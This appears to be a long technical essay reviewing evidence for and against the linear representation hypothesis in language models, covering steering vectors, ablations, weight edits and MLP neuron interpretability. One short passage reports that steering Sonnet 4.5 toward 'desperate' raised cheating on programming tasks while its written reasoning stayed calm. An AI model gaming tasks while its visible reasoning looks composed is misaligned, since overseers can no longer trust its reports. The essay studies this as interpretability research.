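Turner and colleagues tested the wedding vector by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. They compared GPT-2-XL's perplexity with and without the vector on sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings. They also tested putting the word "weddings" before each sentence instead of adding the vector. For each intervention, they divided the perplexity with it by the perplexity without it, so a ratio below 1 means the intervention improved the model's predictions.

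| Intervention | Wedding-related sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| The word "weddings" in front | 0.890 | 1.132 |

The vector helped slightly more than the word where weddings were relevant and did no harm elsewhere. This is close to what linearity predicts for a vector added at modest strength. The vector barely changed how often the model answered general-knowledge questions correctly.

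Stronger steering had side effects. Turner and colleagues used a steering vector to make OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. The vector raised the share of positive reviews that turned negative from 17.5 to 43.2 percent, and the share of negative reviews that turned positive from 44.5 to 56.4 percent. But the perplexity of the continuations, as measured by another model, also rose from about 9 to between 21 and 24, so the text was considerably less natural.

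Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors on 570 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which they describe as no significant effect. But each question had been reduced to two options, so guessing gives 0.5. Subtracting the vector for making things up caused the largest drop, to 0.57, which removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing. Most of the other changes were much smaller.

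Emotion vectors are meant to affect a wide range of behaviour, but their effects are related to what they detect. Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of 64 activities and computed an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. The "blissful" vector was more active when the model considered activities with high scores, and the "hostile" vector was more active for those with low scores. Adding "blissful" at the tokens that describe an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead would be chosen about 77 percent of the time.

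Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's association with the scores and how much adding the vector changed them was 0.85. Such a strong correlation would be unlikely if adding the vectors only disturbed the model in arbitrary ways.

The effects are not always visible in the text. In the programming tasks, adding the "desperate" direction increased cheating while the model's written reasoning remained composed. Subtracting the "calm" direction also increased cheating, but it produced outbursts in capital letters.

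### Removing the sentiment direction

All of these experiments change what the model does by adding a direction. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) removed one in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* to find out how much a model normally depends on it. They looked for a direction that separates positive from negative texts, using simple film reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it" and varying the adjective and the verb.

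They found the direction in several ways, including the difference of means and logistic regression. They also used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swapping readings along it has the largest possible effect on the output. If h comes from a positive review and g from a negative one, the swap is

h′ = h + (g · v − h · v)v

In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the difference of means and logistic regression gave almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99. Their cosine with the direction from distributed alignment search was 0.87. Tigges and colleagues then tested all three methods in Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, by counting how often a swap reversed the predicted sentiment:

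| Method | Simple reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

The directions came only from the simple reviews, but some of the effect carried over to text written by real people. How much carried over depended heavily on the method, though all three methods seem to find roughly the same direction.

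The ablation used Pythia-2.8B and real reviews that contain at least one comma and that the model classifies correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. Ablating the direction found by distributed alignment search at every token and layer reduced accuracy to 62 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 percent. This is a weak control, because a random direction usually carries little of an activation's variation, but the difference between the two effects is very large.

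Removing the direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the drop from removing it everywhere. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model apparently collects the sentiment of a phrase there and uses it later. When Tigges and colleagues replaced the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation, accuracy fell by 19 points, only one more than when they removed just the direction. Almost all the information that the commas contribute to this task therefore seems to lie along that direction. Accuracy was still 12 points above chance after the direction was removed everywhere, so the model must also have some information about sentiment outside this direction.

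They also added larger and larger negative multiples of the direction to GPT-2 Small's activations while it continued an enthusiastic review. The continuations became gradually more negative and stayed mostly coherent.

It is less clear that this line is one feature. Tigges and colleagues also found a direction x for words with any emotional charge, good or bad. If y is the sentiment direction, x + y can serve as a direction for "positive" and x − y as one for "negative". The same activations can be described equally well using one feature for charge and one for sentiment, or one for positive and one for negative.

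### A weight edit that amounts to steering

A steering vector usually has to be added again each time the model runs, but one can also build it into the weights. Suppose an MLP layer's neurons have the outputs n, so that the layer adds W₂n to the residual stream. If we replace W₂ with W₂ + vsᵀ, where s has one entry per neuron, the layer adds

(W₂ + vsᵀ)n = W₂n + (s · n)v

The edited layer steers along the fixed direction v with a strength of s · n, which depends on the text. If s = −W₂ᵀv, the strength is −(W₂n · v), so the edit ablates v from the layer's output.

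This helps to explain a widely discussed result from November 2026. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, lists the results:

| Test | Before | After |
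|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that ran into the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

As the last row shows, the small model's problem was that it tended to repeat the same few lines until it ran out of space. During such a loop, its residual stream shifts in a consistent direction, so Astra edited two layers to make their outputs push it in the opposite direction.

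Takehi and colleagues present this as a new ability of language models to program weights directly. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to a known kind of steering, which pushes activations along a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. Astra had obtained the direction in a familiar way, from short artificial texts with and without repetition. Wang and colleagues found that these texts worked substantially better than the small model's own outputs. They improved the edit further by keeping the direction and training the vector that determines the strength (s in the formula).

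Barry replaced most of Astra's eight-hour search with a standard optimisation method that took a few minutes and changed an eighth as many weights. Barry also reports that an ordinary steering vector achieves the same result.

Although the direction came from texts about repetition, opposing it improved the model's performance on mathematics and instruction following. This is what we would expect if the model represents looping in the same way across tasks. The edit does not seem to have made the model more capable, since Astra could not meaningfully improve the performance on mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops.

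## What does steering's success or failure show about linearity?

Most of the steering results so far are averages over many prompts. If one direction represents a behaviour, adding it should push the model the same way on every prompt, but an average can't show whether it does. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured the effect on each prompt separately.

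They applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to 40 datasets of two-option questions, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they measured the log odds between the two answers, which is the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the log odds as a function of strength. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

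### One vector, opposite effects

In every dataset, steerability varied widely between questions, and in several it was negative for almost half of them. The vector for accepting correction was among the more consistent. The questions about preferring immediate rewards fell into two separate clusters.

Part of the variation came from the answer format, not the behaviour. Some vectors worked better when the matching answer was labelled B, others when it was labelled A, and many worked better when it was "Yes" than when it was "No". This can reverse a vector's effect. Suppose a vector raises the log odds of the matching answer by 0.5, but also raises the log odds of B over A by 1. The log odds of the matching answer then rise by 1.5 if it is B and fall by 0.5 if it is A. If the matching answer is A in half the questions, the vector steers the model the wrong way on that half, even though both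 effects are linear and the average change is 0.5 in the intended direction.

Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the data they computed the vectors from. If letter and behaviour add, balancing removes the letter from the difference of means. The bias may therefore mean that the two don't add. But it could also arise because the behaviour's direction overlaps with the one that later layers use to choose a letter, just as steering toward informality raised the French reading when those two directions had a cosine of 0.2.

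Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets were too small or of too low quality, that the model does not represent these behaviours linearly, or that the model represents what people regard as one behaviour as several. Only a non-linear representation would count against the linear representation hypothesis. Steerability was similar across the two models, so it seems to depend mostly on the dataset, but this is consistent with all three explanations.

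The vectors mostly still worked when the prompt included added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is inconvenient, because people usually want to steer a model toward something it wouldn't otherwise do.

### Do the training examples agree?

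Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, looked for properties of the training data that predict reliability. Braun used the same method with 36 datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for the individual training questions had a higher cosine with their average, the steering vector v. It was also more reliable when v separated the two kinds of activation well. A standard measure of separation is

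d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / s

where m₊ and m₋ are the average readings along v for the two kinds of answer and s is the standard deviation of the readings within each kind.

Braun concludes that steering fails because a fixed vector is too simple to approximate representations that are often non-linear. This would explain the correlations, but so would, for example, unrelated differences between the answers. Suppose two questions give the activation differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it. These cosines fit either explanation. If the second coordinate stands for something unrelated to sycophancy, such as the tone of the answers, the features add and (1, 0) is exactly the right direction. If the model instead treats the two questions as different kinds of sycophancy, (1, 0) is a compromise that fits neither.

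*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), which has the same main findings, concludes more cautiously that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. This doesn't establish whether the model represents the behaviour with a curve, several directions or none.

### Thirty-six models

Most steering papers test only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

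How much these results bear on linearity depends on the method. One of the three, DoLa, adds no vector but compares the model's final prediction with the logit lens's prediction at an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, it improved accuracy in two of ten models, changed nothing in five and reduced accuracy in three. DoLa is based on the idea that facts emerge gradually over the layers, but da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose sharply at the same layer. This finding weakens the case for DoLa without counting against the claim that features are directions.

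Task vectors, the second method, replace the whole activation, so they can work or fail however it encodes the task.

Function vectors are the most relevant, because they are added to the activation. Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer, between 2 and 1,024 attention heads, and strengths from 0.5 to 64, and still found models in which the vectors worked poorly, including Mistral 7B v0.3. But function vectors also depend on the assumption that a few attention heads carry the task. Nadaf's vectors don't depend on it, and they worked well for plurals in all six models tested, two of which were versions of Mistral 7B. This suggests that function vectors may work poorly in some models because of how the heads are selected.

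### Steering against prompting

An alternative to steering is to ask the model for the desired output in the prompt. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which are responses that another model wrote to include the concept.

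The steered model then answers ordinary instructions, and a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any criterion makes the overall score 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

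They also measured how well each method detects the concept in a text. The table shows averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetuning that edits activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
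| Autoencoder feature chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained to make the responses likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. This is the difference between what Garg and colleagues call a probe vector and a representation vector. Detection was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914, so the detection scores are not strong evidence that the model represents the concepts as such.

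Prompting outperformed steering, which matters when choosing a method but is weak evidence against linearity. A prompt changes activations at many layers and positions, in a way that suits each instruction. The linearity hypothesis doesn't imply that one vector at one layer can match this.

The damage steering does to the model is a more direct problem for linearity, since adding one feature should leave the others unchanged. In AxBench, answers followed the instructions less well as steering strength increased, whatever the method. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) reports that steering often makes models perform considerably worse, and that many papers either underestimate this or don't measure it.

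### Better vectors of the same form

If a steering vector fails, the feature may not be a direction, or the researcher may have found the wrong direction. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second problem. One training question used in Panickssery-style steering asks whether to keep a secret gold deposit or report it. Cao and colleagues appended the answer "(A)", for keeping the gold, added the wealth-seeking vector, and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. It wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth. The method computes its vector from activations at the answer letter, but the activation at the letter A evidently didn't represent an intention to keep the gold.

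Cao and colleagues instead find the vector v by gradient descent, using pairs of complete responses, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows the opposite. Training adjusts v so that adding it raises the probability of the first response relative to the second. Half of the training steps subtract v instead, and adjust it to lower that relative probability. The resulting vectors have opposite effects when added and subtracted, but here this is not evidence for linearity, because they were trained to have those effects.

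In a follow-up to AxBench, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, compared several ways of finding the vector. Their own method, RePS, trains a vector so that adding it makes the response with the concept more likely than an ordinary one, and ablating it does the opposite. Apart from prompting, every row in this table adds a fixed vector at a single layer:

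| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Trained to make the responses likely | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

AxBench had used the training objective in the third row and got an average of 0.026, the worst score of all. Wu and colleagues kept that objective but varied the vector's strength at random during training, searched more widely for good settings, and got an average of 0.65. AxBench's low score came from how the vectors were trained, not from a lack of directions for these concepts.

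On Gemma-3-27B, a newer and larger model, a RePS vector scored 1.269 and prompting scored 1.547. LoRA, a common finetuning method that makes a more flexible change at several layers, scored only 0.982 when trained with the same objective. Wu and colleagues think better settings might have helped LoRA, but a fixed vector is clearly less limited than the difference-of-means results made it seem.

Steering with a fixed vector can also fail when a feature is perfectly linear. Suppose we want to make every text neutral in sentiment, and one text's activation measures 3 along the sentiment direction while another's measures −2. We have to subtract 3 from the first and add 2 to the second, which no fixed vector can do. Ablation can, because the amount it subtracts depends on the activation. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* generalises this by adding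 a vector that depends linearly on the activation. In a small artificial classification task, this method worked better than a fixed vector when steering required a more complex change, but it needed more data than a fixed vector for easy changes.

### Many vectors, one effect

Success is also hard to interpret, because very different vectors can have about the same effect. Braun built vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt. Vectors from different prompt types pointed in clearly different directions, but they performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

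This can happen even if the representation is exactly linear. In the earlier example of French and English texts, French adds (2, 0) to an activation and each degree of informality adds (1, 1). Suppose the model's output language depends on the activation's dot product with (1, −1). Adding either (2, 0) or (0, −2) raises that dot product by 2, so both vectors turn neutral English into French, even though they are orthogonal. The only difference is that (0, −2) also makes the text formal, so a test has to measure formality as well as language to distinguish them.

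In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) turn this into a general argument. For small changes, adding αv to an activation changes the logits by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian from that layer to the logits. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v. Unless J has full rank, there are infinitely many such v₀, so we can't tell from the effect of steering whether the model itself uses v or one of the vectors v + v₀.

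The argument holds for a single text, but J differs from text to text. For v and v + v₀ to be equivalent in general, they must meet a much stronger condition: Jv₀ has to be zero for every text. J also has more rows than columns, since the vocabulary is larger than the residual stream, so there may be no nonzero vector that it maps exactly to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions have almost no effect, but they estimate this from how activations vary over 200 prompts. A direction along which activations rarely vary could still affect the model's output, and they acknowledge that they haven't verified the connection between variation and effect.

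The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each test added a random vector of length 1, orthogonal to the steering vector v, and classifiers scored the resulting text. Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) measured the change from steering with v alone. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged between 0.06 and 0.19, which is negligible by convention.

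However, v + v₀ still contains all of v. If a trait depends on only one direction, adding a random orthogonal vector should make little difference to it, so the linear representation hypothesis predicts this result too. The two vectors also differ in their other effects. When v₀ was as long as v, adding it changed the next-token logits by 54 to 105 percent as much as adding v had.

Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this change was smaller than the distance between the logits after adding v and the logits after adding a random vector instead. The ratio of the change to that distance ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. But two orthogonal vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so if all directions affected the logits equally, we would expect a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ratios for Qwen were close to this, between 0.67 and 0.73.

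Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with two vectors: the difference of means and the main direction along which the activations vary. The cosine between the vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the texts they produced differed by a Cohen's d of no more than about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions and the difference was 0.19. These differences compare the two sets of steered texts with each other, so they would also be small if both vectors had little effect. In AxBench, a similar main-direction method scored only 0.105 for steering.

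Braun's vectors are better evidence because Braun measured how well each one worked. Together with the French example, they show that a vector can successfully steer toward a trait without being the direction of that trait.

### Do steering vectors contain the right features?

One could try to identify what a steering vector represents by breaking it down into known features. Shukla did this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* (listed for ICML 2026) for 950 concepts from AxBench and a set of security topics, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. If a vector encodes a concept, the sparse autoencoder feature for that concept should be one of the vector's main components.

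The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 percent of cases, which is not significantly more than chance. Vectors computed directly from activations resembled some of the autoencoder's features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour and were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts.

Shukla presents this as a test of the linear representation hypothesis, but the result also depends on whether the autoencoder has found the right directions and whether their labels are correct. AxBench gives reason to doubt both. Features chosen by label detected their concepts with an average AUC of only 0.695. Choosing features with training data raised the average to 0.917, so other features often matched a concept better than the one labeled with it, but features chosen either way did not steer well.

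An autoencoder learns to break down whole activations, whereas a steering vector is either a difference between activations or a vector found by gradient descent. A steering vector may contain negative amounts of some features, but standard autoencoders allow only positive amounts.

The vectors may also be flawed. The formatting features suggest that the examples with and without the concept differed in layout, and that the difference of means included this difference. A vector found by gradient descent only has to change the output, and may do so in ways that no text does. Shukla's result therefore shows that the vectors and the dictionary are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

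### One direction, four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports two experiments on common language models that use gradient descent to look for vectors that violate the hypothesis. Each experiment trains vectors to make desired responses likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. One task is to respond with negative sentiment to requests such as writing a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop.

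In one experiment, Hewitt found a single direction v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding αᵢv steers the model toward task i and none of the others. This contradicts what Olah calls intensity as scaling, the idea that a larger multiple of a feature's direction means more of that feature, such as more negative sentiment. In Hewitt's experiment, a larger multiple of v steers the model toward a different task.

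Hewitt found two vectors that each steer toward a different task, but their sum steers toward a third, unrelated task. This contradicts composition as addition, under which the sum should produce both original tasks.

How serious this is depends on whether the two vectors are feature directions at all. Suppose that each task has a score, which is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and that the model performs a task if its score is above 2.5. With these invented effects on the scores, the sum behaves as in Hewitt's experiment:

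| Vector added | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| v₂ | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Adding v₁ produces only task 1, adding v₂ produces only task 2, and adding both produces only task 3. This happens even though the scores add exactly, because each vector contains a share of task 3 that is too small to notice by itself. Hewitt's experiment with sums thus refutes the assumption that a vector that steers toward a task is that task's direction, but it doesn't by itself refute the claim that features add.

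The four strengths are harder to explain in this way. As α grows, a score that is a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily. Once a rising score crosses the threshold, it stays above it, so task 1 should continue when task 2 begins. Task 1 could still stop if the tasks exclude each other and the model performs the one with the highest score. With scores of α − 1 for task 1, 3α − 7 for task 2 and 0 for doing neither, task 1 has the highest score between α = 1 and α = 3, and task 2 has it above that. But a response with negative sentiment can have many other properties too, so exclusion between tasks is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

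The layers after the intervention could easily produce the effect. Let x be the reading along v, and let σ set negative numbers to zero, as in a simple MLP layer. Three neurons are enough to compute

σ(x − 1) − 2σ(x − 2) + σ(x − 3)

which is zero up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, falls back to zero at x = 3 and stays there. A layer with several such groups of neurons would respond to each range of strengths differently. Hewitt concludes that models process directions in a highly non-linear way, and for the four strengths this is the most plausible reading.

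### Are optimised vectors a fair test?

A defender of the hypothesis can object that no text would ever produce these vectors. Gradient descent can adjust all 4,096 coordinates of a vector in a model like Llama-2-7B to meet a handful of requirements. It may produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the model's behaviour on those would be weak evidence about linearity.

Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to consider other steering vectors more natural. An average of many activations is also an odd point in a high-dimensional space, and vectors found by gradient descent steer better and do less damage than averages do. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters would need to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt allows that such a definition may exist.

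Hewitt's point about performance is only partly convincing. Hewitt cites Cao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, but Cao and colleagues' method did slightly worse on average than the difference of means on AxBench's concepts. More importantly, a vector can steer well without being natural. Shukla's gradient-trained vectors, which were optimised only for their effect, had the largest effects but almost nothing in common with the matching features.

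One could define a feature's vector as the average change in activation when the feature is added to a text and everything else stays the same, and require that its strength stay within the range found in real texts. Hewitt's vectors would probably not meet this definition, since their training doesn't tie them to such changes. The question would then be whether the changes for two features add up in texts that have both, which one could answer without steering.

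But this definition would also exclude much of the evidence for linearity. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum pushes the model's activations far outside the range that real texts produce, and most steering vectors come from data in which more than one thing varies. Anyone who counts successes with such vectors as evidence for the hypothesis also has to count failures with Hewitt's vectors as evidence against it.

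Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear and that linear probes and steering often work, but disputes that linearity is dependable enough to build safety methods on. Whether a vector is natural matters less for that purpose, because the vectors developers add to a model are rarely natural either. A developer who has tested one vector for honesty and another for politeness, each at one strength, still has to test the two together and at every strength the product will use.

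## Are MLP activations sums of feature directions too?

Hewitt's experiment with four strengths suggests that a few neurons may be enough to make a model respond to a vector at one strength but not at a larger one. A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, all in its MLP layers, so these layers are the obvious place to look for limits to linearity.

If wⱼ is row j of the matrix W₁ and oⱼ is column j of W₂, the formula for an MLP layer becomes a sum over its neurons:

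MLP(x) = Σⱼ σ(wⱼ · x) oⱼ

Each neuron takes the dot product of the layer's input x with its input vector wⱼ, applies σ, and multiplies its output vector oⱼ by the result before adding it to the residual stream. The output vector is fixed, so the text determines only how much of it the neuron adds, which is why Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector".

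The MLP's output is exactly additive across neurons. If one neuron has an activation of 2 and another has an activation of 3, together they add 2o₁ + 3o₂ to the output, regardless of the other neurons' activations. The vector that Merullo and colleagues used to turn countries into capitals is a sum of this kind.

MLP neurons do not read features additively. Suppose a neuron adds its readings for French and informality, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero. If each reading is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, the neuron's activation is 0 for formal French, 0 for informal English and 1 for informal French. Its response to both features together is not the sum of its responses to each, which lets a layer compute something new.

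Every MLP layer's output is a sum over neurons, even if the weights are random, so this isn't evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis requires the terms of the sum to correspond to features. Each neuron might represent one feature, or each feature might lie along a direction in the space of neuron activations that involves many neurons.

Single neurons are special because, unlike with the residual stream, we can't rotate MLP activations without changing the result. For example, the nonlinearity σ turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which σ leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

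Many current models use a more complicated neuron, called SwiGLU, which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, take as their starting point. Its activation is the product of two parts:

activation = σ(g · x) × (u · x)

Here σ is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can be negative, so the same neuron can add its output vector for some texts and subtract it for others. The neuron's activation is even less linear in the input than before, but the MLP's output is still a weighted sum of the neurons' output vectors.

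### Three features in two dimensions

A model may need to represent more features than it has dimensions. In superposition, it does so by giving them directions that overlap. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (−0.5, 0.87), v_C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The cosine between any two of them is −0.5. The table shows the reading for each feature along its own direction, with negative readings set to zero.

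| Features present | Activation | Readings of A, B, C | After σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, σ removes all the interference and the readings are correct. With two present, each reading is half of what it should be, and with all three present, every reading is zero. The activation is an exact sum of feature directions in every row, but we can recover the features only if they rarely occur together.

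Real features often occur together, as "Paris" and "France" do. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) that researchers have mostly studied superposition in idealised settings, where features are sparse and uncorrelated.

If the two coordinates in the example are neurons, the first one responds to all three features. But a neuron can have several meanings without superposition. Two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are orthogonal and fit into two dimensions without any interference, yet both neurons respond to both features. A forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists this case along with two others, in which the model represents features non-linearly or has a compositional representation without features. (A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated things.)

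A model may also have superposition in some parts but not others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also argues that the stream needs compression much more. This seems right, since the stream carries the results of all layers at once, while a layer's neurons hold only that layer's results and usually outnumber the stream's dimensions.

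### Splitting 512 neurons into thousands of features

The best-known neuron with several meanings comes from an image model and responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models have similar neurons. In a small model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how widely features are spread over neurons by training linear probes that could use only k neurons, for different values of k. If a probe with k = 1 does well, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature. Many features in the early layers needed a combination of neurons, while some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a single feature, such as the language of the text.

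Anthropic's researchers tried to separate the mixed meanings with a sparse autoencoder. Their model had one layer, with 512 MLP neurons. The autoencoder is built like an MLP layer, but with many more hidden units than inputs. If n is the list of the neurons' activations, n̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and fᵢ is the strength of feature i, training minimises

‖n − n̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. (The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink every f and lengthen the directions to compensate.)

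The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that the penalty falls when strengths shrink, even if the same features stay active. Suppose one feature is present with a strength of 3, and λ = 1. The autoencoder then minimises (3 − f)² + f, which is smallest when its estimate f is 2.5. Later designs avoid this, for example by keeping only the k largest strengths and dropping the penalty.

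The autoencoder split the 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which were generally easier to interpret than the neurons. Since W₂ is linear, a feature with direction d in neuron space adds a multiple of W₂d to the residual stream.

This was good evidence that many meaningful directions in an MLP layer don't line up with single neurons. It doesn't show how many features the model has, because the researchers choose the size of the dictionary. Interpretable features alone don't prove that a model has learned anything, because autoencoders can find them even in networks with random weights.

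### Judging a neuron by its output

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers had found many of the first mixed neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable, but 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret in a version with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data. Cammarata concludes that the mixing in InceptionV1 came from design flaws and weak tools, not superposition.

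Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, make a different argument, about language models. Researchers usually describe a neuron by the texts that activate it, but Shone and Dunlap interpret its output vector with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how much a small change to the residual stream raises each token's score. They test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

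One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it raises the score of "John" on both. Judged only by the topics of these prompts, the neuron would seem to have unrelated meanings. An automatic description based on the texts that activate it does not mention the name.

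Shone and Dunlap report three main findings:

- A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- It usually takes changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact.

The 1 percent figure describes only neurons' outputs, so it is narrower in scope than the older studies' results. Each neuron has one output vector, so a neuron whose vector means "John" will add "John" whatever text activates it. A researcher still can't tell from the neuron's activation whether the text is about the Bible or about passwords. Whether "John" is one concept or two also depends on whether we count names or people. And the Jacobian lens describes everything in terms of single tokens, so it is less suited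 to neurons whose output mainly serves later computations.

The finding about layers matters more for linearity. If an output vector has roughly the same effect at whichever layer we add it, its direction has a stable meaning over much of the network, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests it should. The finding also implies superposition in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, which gives about 459,000 output vectors in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Unless most of these vectors nearly duplicate each other, their meanings have to share dimensions.

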